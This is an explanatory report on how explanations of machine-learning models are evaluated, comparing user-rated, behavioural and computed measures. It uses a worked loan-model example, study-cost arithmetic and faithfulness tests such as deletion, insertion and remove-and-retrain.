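# Subjective, objective and computational measures of AI explanations

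## What the three families measure

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to give people information about why a machine-learning model produced an output, or about how the model works in general. Researchers call this information an explanation. They have developed many ways to produce explanations, but judging whether an explanation is good has proved harder. Evaluators use three kinds of evidence: what users report about an explanation, what researchers observe users doing with it, and what a program can calculate from the explanation and the model without users.

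### When a model's output needs explaining

Many models don't need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Explanations are unnecessary when a wrong output has no serious consequences, or when engineers have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that people trust it despite its flaws.

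They argue that the need for explanation arises when the formal statement of a problem leaves something out, which they call incompleteness and distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. A lender that wants a fair model for approving loans may have an idea of fairness that is too abstract to write into the model in full. It can protect the groups it has thought of and still miss a bias that nobody considered. A clinical system can have a similar gap if its designers optimise it for controlling cholesterol and forget to ask whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation gives somebody the chance to notice what the designers left out.

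*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists several more specific reasons for explaining AI outputs in medicine. Physicians have to check the clinical logic behind an output before a high-risk treatment, and they are legally responsible for the outcome. Explanations can also expose errors and false correlations in the training data, and occasionally point researchers to a pattern worth studying.

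These purposes call for different explanations. Someone refused a mortgage may want to know the main reasons, while a court may require a list of every factor. Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021) use these cases in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* to argue that no single explanation suits every purpose. A score therefore means little unless the evaluator knows who will use the explanation and for what.

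### The main forms of explanation

Researchers have studied feature attributions more than any other form of explanation. These give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For a loan decision, the features might be income and repayment history. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions.

For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and feature attributions are usually shown as highlighted regions in a saliency map. Stefanowski describes how he and his colleagues used saliency maps to detect a bias in networks that classified photographs of celebrities' faces. In the photographs, wearing a necktie was strongly correlated with gender, and the networks consistently misclassified people in neckties as not smiling. The researchers then applied methods that remove an unwanted concept from a network without retraining it from scratch.

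A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a decision tree a few levels deep, that an analyst fits to imitate a complex model's outputs. People then read the surrogate in place of the original. How much they learn about the original depends on how closely the surrogate imitates it.

Explanations can also be free text. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) showed people short written messages about the best age to claim Social Security, the US public pension. Text is easy to read but awkward to score by machine. A program can compare the numbers in a feature attribution directly with the model's behaviour, but somebody must first decide what a sentence claims about the model.

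Other forms include counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output ("with a clean repayment record you would have been approved"), and example-based explanations, which point to similar or typical cases. Any of these may be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's general behaviour.

### Why there is usually no answer key

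Researchers test a classifier by comparing its outputs with labels that people have checked. Explanations seldom come with such labels. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers who explain a model after training it do not know its inner workings, so they have no ground truth to compare the explanation with.

Suppose a saliency map highlights the necktie in a photograph of a smiling face. The model may depend on the tie, in which case the map is accurate and the model is at fault. Or the model may depend on the mouth, in which case the explanation method has highlighted the wrong place. The map looks the same either way, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A map that highlights the mouth is no more reliable, because it matches what a person would look at but the model may still use something else.

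One way round the problem is to use data for which the correct explanation is already known. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) evaluated LIME on three synthetic data sets. They generated the data from equations they had chosen, which determined what a correct explanation must contain. Stefanowski cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti that checked explanations against background knowledge. Rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the rules as the number of features grew, and feature-importance methods overlooked relevant features or gave them the wrong weights. The approach is limited because a model trained on the data may have learned something slightly different from the equation that describes it.

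In most real applications nobody has such an equation, so evaluators use proxies, which are measures that stand in for the outcome of interest because they are easier to obtain. Many proxies are now in use, with little standardisation. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys of evaluation published between 2021 and 2025. They found that the same name could refer to different calculations, that the same property went by different names, and that evaluation relied heavily on tests without users. Yet Stefanowski reports a review in which 97 per cent of the papers examined presented explanations as serving users, while most of them included no user study.

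### Subjective, objective and computational

The rest of this report uses the three-way division from *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, by Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023). Three of the four authors list their affiliation as Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI governance tools. They mainly propose computational metrics, which they recommend for automated monitoring of deployed models, so they have an interest in one of the three families. The division itself takes up one paragraph of their literature review and does not depend on their proposals.

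A subjective measure is a score based on what users report, such as trust, satisfaction or felt understanding. The standard example is the explanation satisfaction scale that Robert Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018, in which respondents rate statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) quotes some of the items, including that the explanation "has sufficient detail". The score doesn't measure whether respondents learned anything true about the model, and they may be poor judges of that.

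An objective measure is a score based on what researchers observe users doing, such as how accurately they perform a task, how long they take or how many errors they catch. In the Social Security experiment, Shymanski and colleagues had 189 participants practise on ten scenarios. One group received informative messages after each scenario, another received messages with no new information, and a third received no messages. All participants then completed ten more scenarios without help. The researchers measured how many years each chosen claiming age was from the best one, which doesn't depend on participants' opinions of the messages.

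Zhou and colleagues also include bodily signals in this category, such as skin response, which some researchers treat as an indicator of trust. Behaviour still needs interpretation, though. Munoz and colleagues cite a study in which Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann took quick and accurate decisions as a sign that users had understood. Accuracy is better evidence of understanding than speed, since people also decide quickly when they have stopped paying attention.

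A computational metric is a score that a program calculates from the model and the explanation, without involving users. For example, a program can run a surrogate decision tree and the original model on the same thousand cases and count how often their outputs agree. If they agree on 900, the score is 0.9. This measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Many authors call the same property fidelity or correctness. Other computational metrics measure other properties. Munoz and colleagues, for example, score how simple and stable an explanation is.

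One study can use measures from several families. In 2018, for example, Menaka Narayanan and colleagues recorded both satisfaction and task performance. The results of different measures can conflict, as Shymanski and colleagues found when they compared ratings with test errors.

The division predates the 2023 paper. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) relates it to cognitive psychology, where researchers commonly distinguish subjective from objective measurements. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues split measures that involve people into subjective and objective ones and treated calculated metrics as a separate group. Munoz and colleagues use much the same scheme, with all three groups on the same level.

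### How the division fits older ones

The taxonomy that a reader will meet most often is older still. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts experts to work on the real task or a part of it, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, which lay people can do. A common one is forward simulation, a test in which users predict the model's output on an input, with that output withheld.
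- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. Some formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, serves as a proxy for quality.

Functionally grounded evaluation corresponds closely to the computational family. The other two categories cut across the subjective and objective families, because the realism of a task doesn't determine what kind of data a researcher collects. When a doctor uses an explanation in a clinic, a satisfaction questionnaire and the doctor's rate of correct diagnoses are both application-grounded measures, but the first is subjective and the second is objective. Within human-grounded evaluation, forward simulation is an objective measure, and asking people to pick the better of two explanations is a subjective one. A description of a user study therefore needs both labels. Munoz and colleagues also mention the older taxonomy, but they classify all of it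 as "qualitative assessments", which is a poor fit for evaluation by formal calculation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of models in question, a condition that later authors often drop. They also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. On this view, a shallow tree counts as a good explanation because somebody has shown that people understand shallow trees.

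Other authors use only two categories, and Speith and Langer describe two such schemes. Adrien Bibal and Benoît Frénay separate user-based from heuristic-based methods, and Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo separate human-centred from objective ones. Both schemes divide methods by whether people take part in the evaluation.

| Family | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Bibal and Frénay | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|
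| Subjective | Application-grounded or human-grounded | User-based | Human-centred |
| Objective | Application-grounded or human-grounded | User-based | Human-centred |
| Computational | Functionally grounded | Heuristic-based | Objective |

The last column is easy to misread. Vilone and Longo call a method objective if it involves no humans, and many others do too. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) presents its catalogue of quantitative methods as an answer to the call for "objective, quantifiable" evaluation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) likewise contrasts objective evaluations, which are automated, with human-centred ones. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) defines objective criteria by a machine outcome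 and subjective criteria by a human outcome, so a user's test score would count as subjective.

Zhou and colleagues use "objective" in two senses in one paper. They class response time and task performance as objective metrics, but elsewhere they call evaluations with human participants subjective and calculated metrics objective. Speith and Langer acknowledge in a footnote that psychologists might call a quiz on how a system works an objective test, but they class it as a human-centred method. When a method is said to do well in an "objective evaluation", readers can check for a description of participants. If there is none, the score is computational. Below, "objective" always refers to observed behaviour.

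Some taxonomies sort measures by what they assess instead of where the evidence comes from. Löfström and colleagues group criteria from fifteen surveys by whether they concern the model, the explanation or the user. The Co-12 scheme of Nauta and colleagues lists twelve properties an explanation might have. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sort 41 groups of metrics by the quality they target, the type of explanation they suit and how much they depend on context.

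Speith and Langer group evaluation methods by whether they assess the information in an explanation, people's understanding of it, or its success in achieving a wider goal such as warranted trust or better decisions. When they crossed these three groups with the human-centred/objective split, they found examples for five of the six combinations, but no objective method that assessed a wider goal without involving people. They drew on a single earlier review and did not claim that their examples were representative, but the gap is plausible because a program without access to users cannot measure whether their decisions improved.

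These schemes are all compatible with the three families. They specify what to measure, but an evaluator still has to decide whether to measure it by running a questionnaire, observing a task or writing a program.

### A loan model with a known answer

The three families are easier to compare using an invented example in which the correct explanation is known. A lender's model uses four yes/no features. Each "yes" adds that feature's weight to a score, each "no" adds nothing, and the model approves the loan if the score is 6 or more.

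One applicant has all four features, so the score is 10 and the model approves. Two explanations of this result each divide the score among the features in shares that add up to 1.

| Feature | Weight in the model | Share in explanation A | Share in explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Clean repayment record | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Savings | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Long-held bank account | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

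Explanation A is correct because each share is the feature's weight divided by the total. Explanation B gives the same four numbers in reverse order and is wrong about every feature. "Correct" here means correct about the score. The approval is a yes-or-no decision that also depends on the threshold, and we would need a further definition to divide it into shares.

A loan officer who sees B but not the weights has little basis for judging whether B is accurate. The shares add up, the layout is identical, and a lender might care a lot about how long someone has held an account.

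An evaluator using a subjective measure would show A to some officers and B to others, then ask how satisfying they found the explanation. An evaluator using an objective measure would give both groups new applicants, each lacking one or more of the features, and record how often the officers correctly predict whether the model approves. A computational metric involves no officers. A program changes one "yes" at a time to "no" and checks whether the score falls furthest for the features with the largest shares.

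## Choosing measures for a claim and a budget

The questionnaire, the prediction test and the program in the loan example each support a different claim, so an evaluator should choose the claim first. The lender may want to say that the explanation reflects the model, that officers who read it can predict the model's outputs, that they make better lending decisions, or only that they are willing to use it. Officers could be willing to use even explanation B, which is incorrect.

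### From claim to evidence

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Family | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation reflects the model | Two different faithfulness tests on the model, plus a trial of the method on a model whose workings the evaluator knows | Computational | Experts agree that the explanation looks right |
| Users can predict the model | Forward simulation on new inputs, with a comparison group | Objective | Users say they understand |
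| Users decide better | Accuracy on the real decision or a close imitation, with and without the explanation, including cases where the model is wrong | Objective | Users follow the model more often |
| Users are willing to use it | Ratings from the intended users, compared with their ratings of another explanation | Subjective | Users prefer the explanation to none at all |

Passing one faithfulness test is weak evidence that an explanation method is faithful. Researchers test saliency maps by randomising the model's parameters, altering the input or retraining the model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that these tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, describe another check, in which the evaluator uses a transparent model such as a decision tree and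 compares the explanation with the model's actual rules.

Passing all of these gives little evidence about the other three claims. For example, a counterfactual explanation that a loan would be approved if the applicant were ten years younger may describe the model exactly, but the applicant can't act on it.

To test a claim about how explanations affect decisions, a study needs a comparison group that sees the model's recommendation without the explanation. If that group gets no AI help at all, any improvement may come from the recommendation rather than the explanation.

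Claims about willingness are the easiest to support with weak evidence. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, so higher satisfaction than with no explanation is weak evidence that an explanation is good. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues also cite a review that considered satisfaction ratings more informative from experts than from lay people.

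Researchers often choose the claim without asking the people it concerns. In *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024) examined 53 papers that involved users. About 85 per cent had users evaluate the system, but only 28 per cent studied users' needs beforehand.

### A developer, a regulator and a clinician

In spring 2025, twenty researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to design reusable experiments for evaluating explanations. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report the group's proposals for several kinds of user.

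A developer wants to find and fix the model's errors. The participants sketched an experiment in which medical experts correct the outputs of a flawed tumour classifier, some with explanations and some without. The developers then retrain the model on each set of corrections and compare the results. The participants suggested using 20 images, with the model wrong on three, because experts who see many errors may stop trusting it. The developer also needs computational tests of faithfulness and stability, since an unfaithful explanation leads people to fix the wrong thing. User satisfaction matters less for this purpose.

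A regulator or auditor has to judge the whole system. The seminar's list for audits includes faithfulness, stability, coverage of as many cases as possible, and a test of whether the auditor understands the system. It also includes the auditor's reported trust, which is hard to defend as evidence because an auditor can feel confident about a biased model. The list leaves out reliance and the joint performance of user and model. Even with good explanations, nobody can fully check a lender's refusals, because the lender never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

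A clinician wants better decisions about patients. In the seminar's example, an intensive care bed becomes free and a nurse must choose who gets it. The nurse chooses alone, then sees the model's ranking, with or without an explanation, and chooses again. The model is right 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers report results separately for the cases where it is wrong, which shows whether the explanation increases overreliance. Afterwards, the nurse answers questionnaires on trust and satisfaction, which serve as secondary measures.

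The participants in such a study have to be nurses or other health professionals. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers because their participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training assessing a breast cancer model.

### How the families compare

| | Subjective | Objective | Computational |
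|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Payments to participants; cheap to add to a study already under way | Payments for longer sessions, plus the work of building a task | Programming and computing time |
| Speed | Often days online, much longer with specialists | The same, after the task is ready | Often minutes or hours; longer if the test retrains the model |
| Repeatability | Ratings shift with wording, task and respondents | Scores shift with task and participants | Exact with the same code, data and settings |
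| Scale | Many people, few explanations each | Usually dozens of cases per person | Thousands of explanations |
| Dependence on a user group | High | High | None, so the score says nothing about any group |

*Unifying VXAI* cites research in which people rated the same explanation differently depending on the task and their cultural background. A lender that tests explanations on British loan officers can't assume that loan officers in other countries would rate them the same way.

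Rerunning the same code for a computational metric gives the same score, but two teams who alter the input differently can get different scores for the same explanation. Still, developers can rerun the metric after every change to the model, whereas a user study covers only the version that people saw.

### How many people, and at what price

The number of participants needed depends mostly on the size of the difference the evaluator hopes to detect. Researchers express this size as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If officers who see explanation A predict 75 per cent of outcomes correctly, officers who see B predict 65 per cent, and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, d is 0.5.

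With two groups and the usual 5 per cent significance test, each group needs about 16/d² people for 80 per cent power, which means the study would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a two-sided 5 per cent test and for 80 per cent power.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid each lay participant £3 for an estimated 20 minutes on Prolific, a recruitment website. At the same rate, a 40-minute session would cost £6 per participant.

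| d | People per group | People in total | At £3 each | At £6 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 | £150 | £300 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | £384 | £768 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | £2,400 | £4,800 |

These figures cover only payments to participants. The website's fees, a pilot study and the researchers' time are extra, and the researchers' time may well cost more than the participants'.

Baer and colleagues' study shows how easily a sensible budget can turn out too small. They put about 50 people in each of four groups, enough to detect a d of 0.5 with the one-sided tests they had planned. But the groups that saw fully correct and 85 per cent correct explanations differed by 6.6 percentage points (d = 0.31), and the comparison was inconclusive. By the 16/d² rule, detecting a difference of that size takes about 167 people per group, which would cost roughly £1,000 for the two groups. The researchers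 had also planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but it was 23.7 in the group that saw fully correct explanations.

Evaluators should also allow for people whose answers they can't use. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, recruited 192 people and kept 166. At that rate, an evaluator who needs 128 usable participants should recruit about 148. Losses vary, though. Baer and colleagues screened people with a comprehension check and then excluded nobody from their final sample.

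The fake-review study saved money by showing every participant both kinds of explanation. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 32 people can give the same statistical precision as 128 who each see only one kind. This design works well for comparing preferences, but it is risky for testing understanding, because what people learn from one explanation carries over to the next.

A study that takes 20 minutes from each of 128 clinicians uses about 43 hours of clinical time. At an assumed £100 an hour, that costs nearly £4,300, compared with £384 for lay participants, and finding 128 willing clinicians is harder than paying them. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites a review in which studies of explanations for medical images averaged 8.3 participants and never had more than 21. A study with two groups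 of about ten has 80 per cent power only if the effect is very large, with a d of roughly 1.3 or more. A null result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that the explanation doesn't help.

### Screening before testing

Evaluators often save money by working in stages. They screen explanations with a program, then try the remaining ones on a small group of users, and finally test the best in real use.

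Suppose the lender has ten candidate explanation methods. Testing all of them against one comparison group, with 64 people in each group, requires 704 people and costs £2,112 at £3 per person. If a program cuts the list to two, the lender needs 192 people and £576.

Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose this kind of sequence for medical devices. The evaluator first checks whether an explanation stays much the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation, then how well it matches what experts have marked (plausibility), and then its faithfulness. Clinicians see only the explanations that pass all three checks. The researchers tried the checks on two heatmap methods with 150 synthetic mammograms, but did not run the test with clinicians. They set no pass marks, so each evaluator has to justify their own.

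The main risk is that evaluators screen on a poor proxy and discard useful explanations before any user sees them. In an example from Lago and colleagues, a flawed classifier may separate sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the scan. An explanation that highlights this information is faithful but implausible, so evaluators following Lago and colleagues' sequence would drop it at the plausibility stage and not learn what was wrong with the classifier. The same paper also recommends assessing plausibility and faithfulness independently, which is better advice than the order it proposes.

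A cut-off for completeness can do similar damage. A third explanation of the loan model, C, might mention only regular income and a clean repayment record. These account for 7 of the applicant's 10 points, so C fails a rule that explanations must cover 80 per cent of the score. Yet an officer who takes C to mean "approve anyone who has both" would be right about 13 of the 16 possible combinations of features. C may also be easier to remember than four shares. A user test could show whether officers would use C that way, but the cut-off excludes C before it can be tested.

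Including one or two rejected explanations in the user test is a cheap precaution, and the cut-off should be reconsidered if people do clearly better with them. Moshkovitz and colleagues go further by reviving Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that experiments with people come first, and they apply it separately to each score and each task. So far, the evidence is mixed on whether common scores predict how well people do a task.

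The small user test can also mislead. With 20 people per group, it has 80 per cent power only for effects of about d = 0.9 or larger. It is good for finding confusing wording and broken instructions, but too small to rank explanations with similar effects.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Nauta and colleagues of about 300 papers from leading conferences. One in three of those papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, and one in five tested with users.

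Suh and colleagues' own count is much lower. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, which is 0.7 per cent of the 18,254. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss user studies that the title or abstract didn't mention. The researchers say that even a tenfold undercount would only bring the figure to 7 per cent.

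In the newest count, Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 11 per cent included user studies and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. A language model labelled the papers and agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a sample of only 25 answers. The count also excludes human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. For mainstream machine-learning research, 11 per cent is still a better estimate than 0.7 per cent, because the labels didn't depend on finding keywords for user testing in a paper's abstract.

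User studies can be weak. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report the number of participants, and several had only two or three experts. Many measured little more than whether people thought the method was explainable.

Practice outside published papers may be no better. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Four had run user studies and twelve had used quantitative metrics. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

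At Dagstuhl, Simone Stumpf said that the field lacks consistent measures of understanding, satisfaction, trust and reliance, as well as shared terms for the technical measures. Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications, in which he found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI. The Dagstuhl report notes that researchers have done little work on questionnaires for self-reported understanding, although scales for satisfaction and trust exist.

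Nava Tintarev pointed out that replications are scarce. This affects budgets because the 16/d² rule requires a plausible value for d, and a single earlier study is a poor guide to it. Where no replications exist, it is safer to base d on the smallest difference that would change the decision to use the explanation.

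## Computing whether an explanation matches the model

Most faithfulness tests change the input and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. Others retrain the model, scramble its weights or compare the explanation with an answer the evaluator already knows. Any of these tests can pass a wrong explanation or fail a correct one.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and measures how quickly the model's output falls. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. In the loan example, removing a feature means changing its "yes" to "no". Explanation A ranks regular income first, so the program changes that, records the new score, does the same for the repayment record, and continues until no features are left.

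| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in A's order | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Score, in B's order | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.625 |

The last column summarises each row as the area under its curve. If n is the number of features and sₖ is the score after k removals, then

area = [ (s₀ + s₁)/2 + (s₁ + s₂)/2 + … + (sₙ₋₁ + sₙ)/2 ] ÷ (n × s₀)

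Each term in the brackets is the area of the strip under the curve between one removal and the next. For A, the strips are 8, 4.5, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 15. Dividing by 4 × 10 gives 0.375. For B, they add up to 25, which gives 0.625. A lower result is better. A random order averages 0.5, because each removal lowers the score by a quarter of its starting value on average. With only four features, a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching A's result, so evaluators average the area over many inputs.

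In the insertion test, the program starts with four "no" answers and adds the features in the explanation's order. A good explanation makes the score rise quickly, so a higher area is better. A's order gives scores of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10 and an area of 0.625, while B's gives an area of 0.375. Because the loan score is a simple sum, the insertion area is always one minus the deletion area, so the second test gives no new information. When features interact, as they do in most neural networks, the two tests can rank explanations differently.

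The result also depends on which output the program records. If it records the approval (1 or 0) instead of the score, an explanation that wrongly ranks the repayment record above income gets the same 0.375 as A, because in both cases the second removal changes the decision from approval to refusal.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced both tests for images to evaluate their saliency method, also called RISE. The program removes pixels in order of saliency and records the probability that the network gives the class it first chose. They compared RISE with LIME and with Grad-CAM, a method that reads gradients from a network's last convolutional layer. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE had the best scores on both tests. With one standard network, its deletion area was 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion area was 0.727,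 against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the model's output changes. The deletion test does much the same thing, so it probably favours RISE over methods that use gradients.

Both tests also use only the order of the features. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) concentrated the values of one saliency map increasingly tightly without changing their order, in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. The resulting maps looked very different but had identical scores. In the loan example, an explanation with shares of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 gets the same perfect area as A, although the officer would conclude from it that almost only income counts.

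To fix this, they correlate the drop at each step with the value the explanation gave the removed feature. A scores 1, B scores −1 and the lopsided explanation scores about 0.79. When Gomez and colleagues tested saliency methods and attention-based networks on photographs of birds, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.57. For the insertion version they ranged from −0.12 to 0.04, about what random values would give. The researchers don't count this as a failure, since the methods weren't designed to get the sizes of the values right. But a saliency map shows those sizes as colours, so people may read information into them that isn't there.

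### Faithfulness correlation

Another test removes features in groups. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, have a program pick many random subsets S, all of the same size. For each subset, it adds up the attributions and records how far the output falls when those features are replaced. The score is the correlation between the two:

faithfulness = corr over S of ( sum of attributions in S , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

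The loan example has six subsets of two features. Explanation A gives income and the repayment record a combined share of 0.7, and removing both causes a 7-point drop. It gives savings and the bank account a combined share of 0.3, and removing both causes a 3-point drop. A scores 1 because all six subsets fit the same straight line, and B scores −1.

This test uses the sizes of the attributions, but adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the correlation. Shares of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 also score 1, although they suggest the four features matter about equally.

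With more features there are too many subsets to try, so the program samples them and the score becomes an estimate. The size of the subsets also affects the result. When Bhatt and colleagues tested six methods on a network that predicts sepsis from intensive care records, DeepLIFT came first with a score of 0.84 using subsets of 10, but third with a score of 0.43 using subsets of 20.

### What to put in place of a removed feature

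An evaluator can remove a feature from a loan form by changing the answer to "no", but there is no obvious way to mark part of a photograph as absent. The evaluator can turn pixels black or grey, blur them or crop them out, and each choice can create false evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch revealed on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore started the insertion test from a blurred image, which has fewer sharp edges. For the deletion test, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

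Either choice gives the network images unlike those it was trained on. Gomez and colleagues plotted a network's internal representations of 100 bird photographs as a program masked more of each one. With 40 per cent of the image masked, the representations were far from those of ordinary photographs. Blurring shifted the representations less. The output may therefore fall because the black patches are unfamiliar to the network, rather than because they cover something it relied on.

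The way masking damages an image can make a deletion test useless. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran the test on a network trained on ImageNet and found that accuracy fell faster when they masked pixels at random than when they masked them in the order Grad-CAM ranked them. Taken at face value, this result means that a random ranking explained the network better than Grad-CAM did. A likely reason for the result is that Grad-CAM highlights one smooth region, so masking it leaves the rest of the photograph intact, while scattered black pixels damage every part of it.

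The replacement value can also reverse a ranking even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of the lender's applicants have a regular income, 80 per cent a clean repayment record, 40 per cent savings and 10 per cent a long-held account. An evaluator could replace each "yes" with the average for that feature instead of with "no". Removing income then lowers the score by only 0.4 points, because the average for income is already close to "yes", while removing savings lowers it by 1.2 points.

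| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in A's order | 10 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.871 |
| Score, in B's order | 10 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.819 |

B now beats A. Replacing features with "no" measures what the applicant would lose without each one, whereas replacing them with averages measures what sets this applicant apart from others, which B explains better. An evaluator should decide which of these questions the explanation is meant to answer before choosing the replacement.

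Bhatt and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in the sepsis network. With subsets of 20 features, the plain gradient method scored the lowest of the six methods (0.28) when features were set to zero, and the highest (0.63) when they were set to their average in the data.

Normalisation can also make scores unusable. Some versions of the test divide by the difference between the outputs for the original image and the fully replaced one, which fails when the two outputs are nearly equal. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) compared six networks that recognise the state of a driver's eyes, using 500 images for most area scores. For normalised insertion, only 49 images gave a usable score for all six networks. An average over so few images may not represent the rest, so reports should include the number of images each score covers.

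### Removing features and retraining

A network can be trained on altered images so that they don't confuse it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) calls this remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. ROAR ranks the pixels of every image with the explanation method under test and replaces the top share, say 30 per cent, with a constant value in both the training and test images. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy means the removed pixels carried information the task needed.

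They trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels, to average out chance differences between training runs. They also checked the procedure on artificial data whose informative features they knew. Accuracy held steady until the program had removed 75 per cent of the features and started removing the informative ones.

Some respected methods have scored badly on this test. Bhatt and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues as evidence that many gradient-based methods fit to noise. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR to compare eight methods. Integrated Gradients, which satisfies several mathematical axioms for attributions, did poorly at finding the most important pixels, and Grad-CAM did much better.

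That comparison required training 120 networks, three for each combination of eight methods and five shares of pixels. The researchers judged that this would take too much computation on ImageNet, so they used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images.

A bigger problem is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose the lender removes income from its records and trains a new loan model. If people with regular incomes usually have savings, the new model can use savings instead and lose little accuracy. Income would then seem hardly to matter in the test, although it supplies 4 of the applicant's 10 points in the model the lender actually uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

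Retraining may also let the network learn from the removal itself. If the explanation outlines a bird exactly, removing the outlined area leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another distortion, a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps, which also affects a related test called ROAD. ROAR is therefore better evidence of which pixels are informative for a task than of which pixels a particular network uses.

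### Comparing the explanation with a known answer

Evaluators don't need to remove anything if they know where the evidence is. The simplest such test is the pointing game. People draw a box around the object in each photograph, and an explanation scores a hit if its most salient pixel falls inside the box. The score is the percentage of hits. Petsiuk and colleagues reported 87 per cent for RISE on one standard set of photographs, against 80 per cent for the next best method. With a different network, another method came first with 91 per cent, and RISE scored 89 per cent.

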